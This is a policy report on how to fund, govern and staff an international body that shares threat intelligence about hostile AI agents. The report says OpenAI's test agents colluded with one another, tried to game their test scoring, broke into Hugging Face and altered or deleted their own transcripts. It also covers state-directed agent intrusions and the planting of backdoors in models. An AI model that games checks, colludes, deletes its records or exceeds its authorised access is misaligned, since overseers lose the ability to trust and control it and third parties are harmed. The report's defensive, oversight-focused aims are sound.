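# Designing an international body to share threat intelligence about AI agents: funding, governance, membership and government sponsorship

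## What a threat-sharing body for AI agents would do

A threat-sharing body for AI agents is a proposed international organisation that would collect information about harmful activity by AI agents, analyse it, and pass it on to those who can use it. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, with little or no supervision. Companies use agents to write code and run computer networks. People have also directed agents to break into networks since at least 2025, and in July 2026 several hundred agents did so without any person telling them to.

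In May 2026, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed such a body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE). They described in some detail what it should do, but left open who should fund, govern, join and sponsor it. The general idea has support elsewhere. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The panel was small, and some of the researchers work for firms that sell AI security. They disclosed this, and did not include sharing in their examples of recommendations that would help their business.

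### Threat intelligence, and how fast it goes stale

Threat intelligence is analysed information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, which others can use to detect or stop an attack. A log entry showing a connection from an unfamiliar internet address is only data. It becomes intelligence once an analyst links the address to break-ins at two other firms and works out what the intruder did next.

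Some of this information goes out of date within hours. An attacker can easily switch to a new internet address, or alter a malicious file just enough that its digital fingerprint no longer matches the one on blocklists. Security analysts use a scale called the "Pyramid of Pain" to rank clues by how hard they are for the attacker to change, with addresses and file fingerprints at the bottom and the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures at the top. Mittelsteadt and colleagues make the same point about "invariant behaviors", the steps an attacker cannot skip without giving up the goal.

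Agents make the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid even less useful. In 2025 Google documented malware that asked a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. So Mittelsteadt and colleagues want alerts about agents to focus on behaviour, and they think an agent's choice of tools may be an especially durable clue, because only a limited number of tools suit a given job.

The paper also predicts that agents will vary their behaviour more than human attackers do, and may never settle into the habits that defenders learn to recognise. If that is right, the behavioural patterns at the top of the pyramid become less reliable too, a tension the paper doesn't fully resolve. Hardly anyone has the data to say how much less reliable, because research on how hostile agents behave has barely begun.

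### Attacks that people direct

An agentic threat is harmful activity carried out largely by an AI agent. In the more familiar kind, a person picks the victim and the agent performs most of the steps.

The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, detected in September 2025 and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Anthropic's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. By Anthropic's account, AI agents carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign.

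People often repeat that percentage, but it is hard to know what it means. Mittelsteadt and colleagues use it on the first page of their summary, then point out in a note that Anthropic never defined how it measured the figure. Anthropic also didn't make clear whether it counted the human effort of developing the attack methods beforehand, which may have been substantial. If a team spends two months preparing and then lets agents run for a week, the operation is almost entirely automated when measured by commands issued that week, but mostly human when measured by hours of skilled work from the beginning. In the same note, they add that Anthropic did not publish evidence for the Chinese attribution. Outsiders can reasonably accept that agents did a large share of the work, but they can't check the number.

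Anthropic published its account in November, about two months after it detected the campaign. Other companies that might have had the same attackers on their systems had no guarantee of hearing about it sooner.

### Incidents that nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

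Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it had not determined which language model powered them, or whether the model ran on a company's service or was one anyone can download. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case on 20 July as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. A reader that week would naturally have pictured a gang or a government behind the attack.

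The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had been testing how well its models could hack. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart contacted one another, and that about 700 of them eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Many believed that their assigned tasks were impossible, and they were looking for a way around the test's automatic scoring. They had not set out to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that without proper safeguards agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

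Outsiders have checked this account far better than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, which has had no comparable outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research. Both organisations research AI safety. The three spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). That is a short time for a small team facing more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had also found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, which were a main source of evidence. Still, the investigators had no stake in OpenAI's reputation, and they saw the records themselves.

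On 16 October 2026, three months after the breach, three US agencies officially defined this sort of event when they published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" which "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These are the limits the operator has set on the agents' task, or its means of keeping them under human oversight. The agencies use the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident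 Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs them to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The key word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. If an outsider hijacks an agent by planting hidden commands in a text it reads, the agencies treat what follows as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The actions of OpenAI's agents fit the definition because, although OpenAI had told them to hack things inside a test, nobody told them to go after a real company. The agencies also distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system is the target. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

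The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes July tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer refused it. The institute found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale. These were near misses in the ordinary sense, because they could have caused harm and did not, but at least some look like full control incidents under the agencies' definition, because the agents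 did take unauthorised actions. A body that pools reports from several countries would have to pick one meaning for its counts to be useful.

Such events are no longer rare. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, but that number is his alone and he has security services to sell. He fairly objects that NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote their guidance mainly for companies that run agents, while the victims on his list were not training or testing agents. The guidance does tell companies to notify those they have harmed. It also asks them to share details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, with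 the public, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. But it creates no standing channel for warning organisations abroad that the agents have not yet reached.

Useful intelligence about a control incident also differs from intelligence about an attacker, because there is no criminal group to track. Eurasia Review suggests a short standard record: what the agent's assignment and tools were, what it did beyond them, what evidence supports that reading, how the operator detected and contained it, whom it affected, and under what conditions work resumed. Another company could use the record to check whether its own tests have the same gap.

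### Why no single company sees enough

Suppose somebody wants to steal a hospital's patient records. He asks one company's model to summarise what is publicly known about the hospital's software, and a second company's model to write a short piece of ordinary-looking code. A third model, which he has downloaded and runs on a rented cloud machine, combines the results and steals the records. The first company sees a research question, the second sees a programming task, and the cloud provider sees a paying customer using a lot of computing power. The hospital, if it notices anything, sees a visitor from an IP address that nobody has reported. Each of them could examine its own records honestly and find nothing worth reporting.

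Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between two models and succeeded 43% of the time, against 3% when they used the models in isolation. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on them. Real attackers have since combined models too. For example, the people behind a campaign against the Mexican government used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

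GTG-1002 is weak evidence for a sharing body, because the attackers ran the campaign through one company's product and that company caught them by itself. It supports sharing only if future attackers learn not to rely on a single company's product. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence. Hugging Face had the traces of the break-in but could not tell from them where the agents came from, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts.

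The same scattering makes incidents harder to investigate afterwards. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's report on the findings, model providers, resellers, cloud providers and other vendors may each control some of the technical records. Even perfect sharing among providers would miss attacks in which the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own hardware, because no provider sees them and only the victims can report them.

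### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

The ACE proposal has seven authors. Five work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, and the other two belong to the Existential Risk Alliance and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The Hewlett Foundation helped fund the work. Three people at Singapore's Cyber Security Agency reviewed it closely, but their review is not an endorsement. None of the authors lists an employer that is a model provider or cloud provider, the companies whose data the ACE would need.

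They give the ACE three functions, and the hospital case shows how these would fit together.

- **Collect.** The model providers and the cloud provider send in signals that look faintly odd, and the ACE's analysts search for links between them.
- **Communicate.** Once the analysts find a pattern, the ACE alerts the hospital, other providers and the security organisations that serve hospitals. It also receives reports from governments and partner institutions.
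- **Act.** The ACE coordinates a response, so that the companies close the attacker's accounts together. If only one of them does, he can carry on with another company's model.

Collecting intelligence is the least proven of these tasks, though it is the one that most justifies the body. Two companies that each see part of an attack have few ways to tell that the same agent was behind both parts, and tracing scattered outputs back to one origin is also hard. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call both problems active research frontiers. They suggest identity credentials for agents, which a hostile agent has good reason to avoid, and behavioural fingerprints for agents without credentials. A founder should probably treat the early years as partly a research project.

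Communicating is more straightforward, and current practice could be much better. Companies' public reports on AI misuse often omit which version of a model the attackers used, and OpenAI publishes its reports only every few months. Faster public alerts have a drawback, since attackers can read them and adapt. Sharing intelligence is also different from regulation. Slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions for learning, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a government authority. The ACE would handle information sharing, and companies would still have to submit any incident reports they owed their governments.

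Mittelsteadt and colleagues want founders to design the ACE for disruption from the outset, but they place disruption outside the scope of their work and say little about it beyond the principle.

The ACE's defining characteristics are a narrow focus, a public-security mandate and global reach. It would deal only with hostile agents, so fraud, biosecurity and AI policy would not compete for its staff. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues also think cyber threats will probably soon become "nearly synonymous" with offensive agents. If they are right, a body for agents alone would end up covering most of cybersecurity. They define the mission as detecting and disrupting malicious agents, and they published two months before the Hugging Face breach. It is far from obvious whether an agent that breaks into a company to cheat on a test counts as malicious. The ACE should cover such cases anyway, because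 Hugging Face could not have known in the first week which kind of event it was reporting.

The public-security mandate is a duty to protect everyone who could be attacked, members or not. In a typical ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), by contrast, firms, usually from one industry, work together to protect themselves. The mandate is broader because model and cloud providers can sometimes spot an attack at its source, before it reaches a victim, and most potential victims will never join any such body. The body also needs global reach because agents, the computers they run on, their targets and the evidence can all be in different countries.

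The proposal leaves much of the design open. The ACE could be one central organisation, a central analysis team with regional branches, or a set of independent national bodies following common standards. Centralising improves the analysis but creates a single point of failure and more legal and political difficulties. Having more members would give the ACE more information but make it harder for them to trust each other with secrets. Members might send finished reports, or the ACE might place sensors in their systems and receive raw data, possibly including users' conversations, in near real time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call for research into the least data the ACE would need.

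### The decisions, in order

A founder first has to settle the body's scope, above all whether it covers control incidents and near misses as well as attacks. The next step is to check whether an existing organisation could do the job. If none can, the founder has to decide who can join, because membership determines what information the body can get. Legal protection has to be in place before members share any data, because some of it may turn out to be private or commercially sensitive. The founder then needs funding, which could come from fees, donations, governments or in-kind contributions such as computing and staff. For public money, the founder also has to decide which government should give it and on what terms. Funders will expect some control, and the founder has to decide how much they get before accepting any money. An implementation plan would set out all these decisions in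 one document, with a budget and a timetable.

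## What already exists, and whether a new body is needed

Several organisations already share warnings about AI agents or have announced plans to, so the founders of a new one will have to explain what it adds. This section starts with the information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), because most of the newer proposals either copy it or are meant to fix its weaknesses.

### How an ISAC works

When a member of an ISAC notices an attack, it sends in the details. The ISAC's analysts compare these with reports from other members and the government, then tell members what to look for and how urgent it is. The analysts know the industry, so they can say which warnings a hospital or a bank should act on first.

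Much of what ISACs produce is routine. The healthcare ISAC distributes threat alerts and compiles daily reports from public sources, according to Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*. Members also talk to each other directly, and AI threats come up often in the technical committee and special interest groups of the information technology industry's ISAC, according to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* (2025).

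This sharing mostly depends on one person choosing to write something down and another reading it. The electricity industry has gone further with a programme called CRISP, in which utilities install a device that automatically sends raw data about activity on their networks to a central analysis team in near real time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, and they want governments to study a version for AI agents. CRISP shows that competing firms will share raw data if the terms are right. But a model provider's customers may object, because the provider would be sharing data about what they do, whereas a utility shares data about its own network.

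### The US government's AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across US critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the White House's national cyber director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in February 2026 that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

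That month Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official who has since become the agency's acting director, said a draft memo was going round the government. It contained several options and there was no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel it needed "a separate, parallel group" later. He also told the audience that the government did not want to build something too similar to what private companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). (A private group launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. It is not the centre that the Action Plan called for.)

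Seventeen months after the Action Plan, there is no public sign that the government's centre has opened. Attention in Washington has moved to a White House task force on AI, and CISA has been absent from public discussion of it. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. On 12 November the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which relies on a government statement about the meeting, does not mention the AI-ISAC. The standards might eventually give the centre a role or replace it.

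Two smaller US channels exist. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and foreign governments (CISA, 2025). In July 2026 the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. Gold Eagle checks reported flaws, removes duplicates and helps get patches out, but companies still have to report active incidents elsewhere (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

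A good reason to keep flaws and incidents apart is that a system built to distribute patches has nothing to distribute when an agent uses access it should never have had. In that case, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish", as a security consultant put it in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

The AI-ISAC's purpose could also change before it opens. In August 2026 a report urged the US to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). AI companies would gain access to federal services that other sectors have. But an AI-ISAC for that sector would naturally concentrate on protecting AI companies, whereas the ACE exists to have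 those companies protect everyone else.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about the most advanced AI models. The Forum is the only channel already operating that brings the big AI companies together for this purpose.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines the three kinds of information the agreement covers. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or at acting autonomously. The third is threats, defined narrowly as threats to the models themselves from people trying to get into them or manipulate them without permission.

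An attack on a hospital carried out with a model's help may not count as a "threat" in this sense. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could have shared the trick that got round its safeguards, because that counts as a flaw. It is less clear whether the agreement covers the list of targets or the attackers' behaviour inside the victims' networks, which defenders would most want to know. The agreement is also between member firms, so a company in Hugging Face's position, with traces of a break-in but no idea whose agents left them, would have no right to ask the members for information. The Forum says it wants to refine its sharing in ways that support the wider AI industry.

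### SAFE

The most detailed draft of a new channel comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The alliance published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts the public comments.

Members would have to report cases in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also have to report certain near misses. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on the fixes within 90. Members would also preserve the evidence,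 including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it held. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule on motive: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An incident would therefore count even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. SAFE's scope would also include an agent that breaks into a company to cheat on a test, a case that the ACE proposal left open.

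An Nvidia executive told Axios that the model is NASA's aviation safety reporting system, with the software around an agent serving as the flight recorder. The comparison is a bit loose, because NASA's system collects confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff, while accident investigators read flight recorders. OpenAI's agents also found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts, which pilots can't do with a flight recording, so preserving evidence will be harder than the draft suggests.

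SAFE would admit AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and infrastructure operators. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The draft promises independent governance, with no single vendor able to control the findings. Neither Axios nor Infosecurity Magazine reports who would pay for the alliance. Members would have no formal legal protection for what they disclose, and the alliance is counting on the existing habit of sharing in cybersecurity. Another Nvidia executive says there has been "very little pushback", but the draft is easy to support because it doesn't yet require anyone to report anything.

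SAFE would be useful for learning from control incidents but much less useful for catching attackers during an attack. Four business days is quick for a considered account of what went wrong, but far too slow for sharing an internet address that the attacker will drop by the evening. SAFE also depends on somebody recognising that an incident has happened. In the hospital attack described earlier, each company sees only activity that looks normal, so none of them would file a report.

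### INTAiC and the AI Threat Fusion Center

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings world leaders together on security issues, launched the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) in July 2026. Its listed participants include Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance. One of its main goals is to form an international coalition of governments, businesses and civil experts that could respond quickly to AI-related threats, according to CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* (2026).

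INTAiC's workstreams make it less like the ACE than that goal suggests. The first will produce a regularly updated reference on how attackers use AI, focused more on their capabilities and methods than on individual incidents. Defenders could use it to plan next year's budget, but not to stop an attack in progress. The second aims to get researchers and funders to agree on priorities. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) draws on a consultation that the Forum and the French AI safety centre CeSIA held with researchers and funders in ten countries. The first results, towards a joint research roadmap, were due at the Forum's annual meeting in November 2026. A threat-sharing body would benefit from this work, because nobody yet knows how to trace scattered fragments of an attack back to one agent, and research on that problem needs funding.

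Rebecca Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center is only a proposal. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over security fears, and access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that they had to make up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts and no standing way to talk. Her centre would be a permanent, classified channel between US agencies and the leading AI companies. Intelligence agencies would tell companies what hostile groups are trying to do, and companies would tell the agencies what suspicious users are asking their models.

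She wants the centre to put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers first because, she writes, the structures for sharing unclassified information are already more developed in cybersecurity, while for biological risks they do not exist. She also lists several similar US proposals, including one for a "federal fusion point" from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which led the ACE report. A classified centre could handle secrets that an open body should not. But it could warn only people with security clearances unless someone first declassified the warning, so it would be a poor way to reach, for example, a hospital in Brazil.

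### Reports that the law requires

California and the EU both require AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, but the Hugging Face breach shows fairly clearly why a voluntary channel is needed too. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The public has heard about recent cases from AI companies, victims, government testers and independent researchers.

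Better laws could lower the thresholds and require investigations, but they would still leave a gap. A mandatory report goes to an authority and describes an incident that a company has already recognised. Threat intelligence has to go to other companies, often before anyone is sure what they are looking at. A company also writes more carefully to an authority that can punish it, and few lawyers would let an engineer send a regulator the half-formed suspicions that analysts need to compare.

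Voluntary sharing has the opposite weakness, since a company can keep quiet. CNA notes that AI firms often disclosed this year's incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A sharing body would not fix that, so governments need to keep the legal duty to report. It also would not resolve GovAI's complaint about investigations unless its members agreed to let outsiders examine their records.

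| Channel | Backer or funder | Who runs it | Members | What it covers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ISACs | Usually member firms | Usually member firms | Firms in one industry | All security threats to that industry | Operating |
| US government's AI-ISAC | US government | Homeland Security; industry's role undecided | Undecided | AI security threats to US infrastructure | Announced July 2025; no sign of a launch |
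| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member firms | Member firms | Large AI companies | Flaws in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Operating since March 2025 |
| SAFE | Open Secure AI Alliance; no funder named | Independent governance promised | Developers, cloud providers, researchers, infrastructure operators | Incidents and near misses involving agents | Draft, published August 2026 |
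| INTAiC | Paris Peace Forum | Paris Peace Forum, with CeSIA on research | Companies, non-profits, researchers, governments | Trends in AI misuse; research priorities | Launched July 2026; first results due November |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | None yet | US agencies with AI companies | People with security clearances | Classified intelligence, weapons risks first | Proposal |
| Mandatory reports | Governments | California and EU authorities | Companies the laws cover | Incidents above a legal threshold | In force |

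### Testing the case for a new body

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that none of the existing bodies is adequate. They object to ISACs because each serves one industry, while an agent can attack several industries at once using models and computers from several more. They also object that the work of national cyber emergency teams stops at national borders.

IT-ISAC sees no need for a new body. It says ISACs already share AI threats with one another through their National Council, and that the government can already send them intelligence. It calls AI "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal", and phishing, another such tool, has no separate ISAC. ISACs are also less confined than their critics suggest. The financial one has members from more than 70 countries. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a forum for chief executives, already had nearly 50 companies from sectors including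 energy, finance and water when leaders from six more sectors joined in November 2026. It has a two-way channel with ISACs, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* (2026), which reproduces a press release.

IT-ISAC has an interest in the answer, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention. Its post responds to the July 2025 plan and predates both GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face breach. The comparison with phishing works for agents that criminals use as tools, but not for control incidents, where there is no attacker and the company running the agent is the one that needs to explain itself.

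Still, IT-ISAC is right that information can cross industry lines without a new institution. But the exchange it describes is of analysed threats among defenders. It doesn't mention model providers sharing signs of odd behaviour by their customers so that someone can match them with a cloud provider's records. An ISAC could in principle add this. The National Council has considered a cross-industry working group on AI, but Health-ISAC describes the group's subject as how ISACs can use AI responsibly in their own work.

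Mittelsteadt and colleagues are less convincing when they write that the Frontier Model Forum's membership rule "structurally excludes" cloud platforms. Two of the four founding members, Google and Microsoft, run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, and Amazon, which runs the largest, joined in 2024. The rule, as they quote it, admits organisations that can "develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". A cloud provider that offers such models to thousands of customers could reasonably say that it deploys them.

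The rule does exclude cloud companies that only rent out computers, which matters because an attacker running a downloaded model may well choose a small host that asks few questions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues have a stronger case when they call the Forum small and exclusively American. Google is a member, but its cloud division may not share anything, because records of suspicious cloud customers don't fit neatly into any of the agreement's three categories. The main problem is therefore what the members have agreed to share. A handful of companies could fix that by amending a contract, which is much easier than founding an international organisation.

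They also argue that the Forum spreads itself too thinly across AI security, biosecurity and policy. This is a weak reason to found a new body, because an existing one can hire a team for a subject that needs more attention.

The better argument for the ACE is its public-security mandate, since neither the ISACs nor the Forum has a duty to warn anyone outside its membership. SAFE comes closest, because its members would have to notify the organisations their agents had affected and sometimes publish what happened. But that helps those an agent has already affected, whereas the ACE would try to warn those who might be affected next.

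Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept in an appendix that the government's AI-ISAC could become the basis for an ACE, especially if international law makes a global body too difficult. They worry that it would depend on uncertain government budgets, that companies would hesitate to give a government-led body their users' chat logs, and that a domestic body would see too little of what happens in other countries. The second and third worries are good ones, but the first applies just as much to their own plan, which favours government sponsorship.

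### What duplication costs

Even if everyone involved in the hospital attack were unusually alert and reported what they saw, the evidence would still be split among three organisations instead of four. The two AI companies would tell the Frontier Model Forum about a strange research question and a strange piece of code. The cloud provider would tell IT-ISAC about a customer using a lot of computing power, and the hospital would tell Health-ISAC about an unfamiliar visitor. The two ISACs can compare notes through the National Council, but the Forum isn't an ISAC. A new body that received only some of the evidence would scatter it further.

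Each body also takes up its members' time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that the work and expertise required already keep many organisations out of threat-sharing schemes, and that participants often receive large amounts of data with little analysis or context. By late 2026 a large AI company could be dealing with the Forum, SAFE, Gold Eagle, the voluntary reports that NIST and the NSA want, and the authorities in California and Brussels. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The same few security experts would probably have to deal with all of them.

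The definitions also conflict. SAFE's draft would probably count a break-in by a hijacked agent, because it applies regardless of intent, but the US agencies' definition of a control incident excludes it. Adding the two sets of reports together would count some events twice and miss others.

Two bodies do damage when they seek the same reports from the same companies. Bodies with clearly different jobs avoid this problem. Gold Eagle can collect reports of software flaws while SAFE collects reports of incidents, with little loss to either.

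### Whether to join, extend or found

A founder can test each existing body by walking the Hugging Face breach and the hospital attack through it and asking four questions.

1. Can the companies that hold the pieces become members, including model providers, cloud providers and likely victims?
2. Do the rules let them share control incidents, near misses and weak suspicions, as well as confirmed attacks?
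3. Would anybody compare the pieces within hours?
4. Could the body warn a victim who is not a member and is in another country?

If an existing body passes all four tests, the founder should join it and work from inside. If it fails for a reason its members could fix with a new agreement or a bigger budget, the founder should try to extend it. Founding a new body makes sense when the failure comes from the existing body's basic character, such as its classified status, its national mandate or its owners' refusal to serve outsiders.

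As of December 2026, no existing or proposed body passes on every question. The Frontier Model Forum falls short on the first two and has no duty to meet the fourth, though its members could choose to change all of this. The Threat Fusion Center would fail on the fourth by design. SAFE does well on the first, covers most of the second, and partly meets the fourth by requiring members to notify those affected, but its deadlines are far too long for the third.

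SAFE is therefore the best candidate to extend, and it will be easiest to change while it is still a draft. A founder should propose adding a fast channel alongside the four-day reports and a small team of analysts to compare what comes in, and should ask the Forum to send that team its leads. Starting small also has political support. Singapore's prime minister, suggesting a pilot for sharing incident reports in October, warned against beginning with "an elaborate new international architecture" (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, 2026).

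This attempt needs a deadline, perhaps six months, and a clear measure of success. Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models produced several of this year's incidents, commit to reporting through SAFE matters more than its 120 backers. If the companies refuse, or if SAFE's backers don't want the job of catching attackers, the founder should go ahead with a new body. The AI-ISAC shows how planning can drag on without a deadline. Its planners were still considering their options in February, and five months later Hugging Face had to work out for itself who had broken in.

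## Who should be a member

Whether a founder extends SAFE or starts a new body, they have to weigh the evidence new members would bring against how much admitting them might reduce trust. The two most developed membership lists differ greatly in how they balance the two.

### Two lists

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want the ACE to admit cloud providers and model providers of every size, from as many countries as possible. National cyber response teams and ISACs would be partners rather than members, sending the ACE clues from their own country or industry and passing its alerts on to the organisations they serve.

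*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes that a US AI-ISAC include five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It would also include four US agencies: the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| Candidate | What it can see | What it misses | Place in the ACE | Place in Banerjee and Aarne's AI-ISAC |
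|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model providers | Requests to their own models, including attempts to get round safeguards | Other companies' models and downloaded ones | Member | Five named companies |
| Small model providers | The same, for their own models | The same | Member | Not listed |
| Cloud providers | Unusual computing loads, including downloaded models on rented machines | Often, the purpose of the work | Member | Four named companies |
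| Firms that deploy agents | Their agents' assignments, tools and actions | Similar behaviour at other firms | Not listed | Not listed |
| Likely targets | Traces of a break-in | Who or what left them | Reached through partners | Not listed |
| Evaluators | Agents' behaviour in tests, sometimes before release | Most real attacks | Not listed | Not listed |
| Response teams and ISACs | Reports from one country or industry | Activity inside AI companies | Partner | CISA only |
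| Intelligence and police agencies | Hostile groups' identities and plans | Most company records | Not listed | NSA, FBI and ODNI |

The lists differ mainly because the two bodies would protect different people. Banerjee and Aarne worry about attackers who tamper with AI models, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a coding model write insecure software. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely attackers, so it makes sense to include the agencies that track them. The agencies would tell companies who is attacking them, which unpublished software flaws threaten their systems, and what operations are under way. In return, the companies would share incident reports, details of new attack methods, and early signs of coordinated campaigns.

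A body that protects the public worldwide should not have intelligence agencies as members. A European or Indian company would probably refuse to send its users' conversations to an organisation that has the NSA as a member. Even American firms can have divided interests. Carnegie Endowment's *The National Security Implications of Cyber Attacks Against the Financial Sector* warns that US financial firms with business abroad may come into tension with their own government, which makes it harder to share sensitive security information. Intelligence agencies can still be useful as partners that send leads and receive alerts.

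Neither list includes the firms that deploy agents. This is a serious gap for control incidents, because the operator often has the only full record of what it asked an agent to do. OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, but next time the operator could be a bank running another company's model. SAFE's draft would admit such firms, and the body should admit them too.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues give good reasons for admitting small model providers, whom Banerjee and Aarne leave out. A weaker model can carry out one step of a larger attack, attackers can hijack it, and it may be able to run an attack by itself as it improves.

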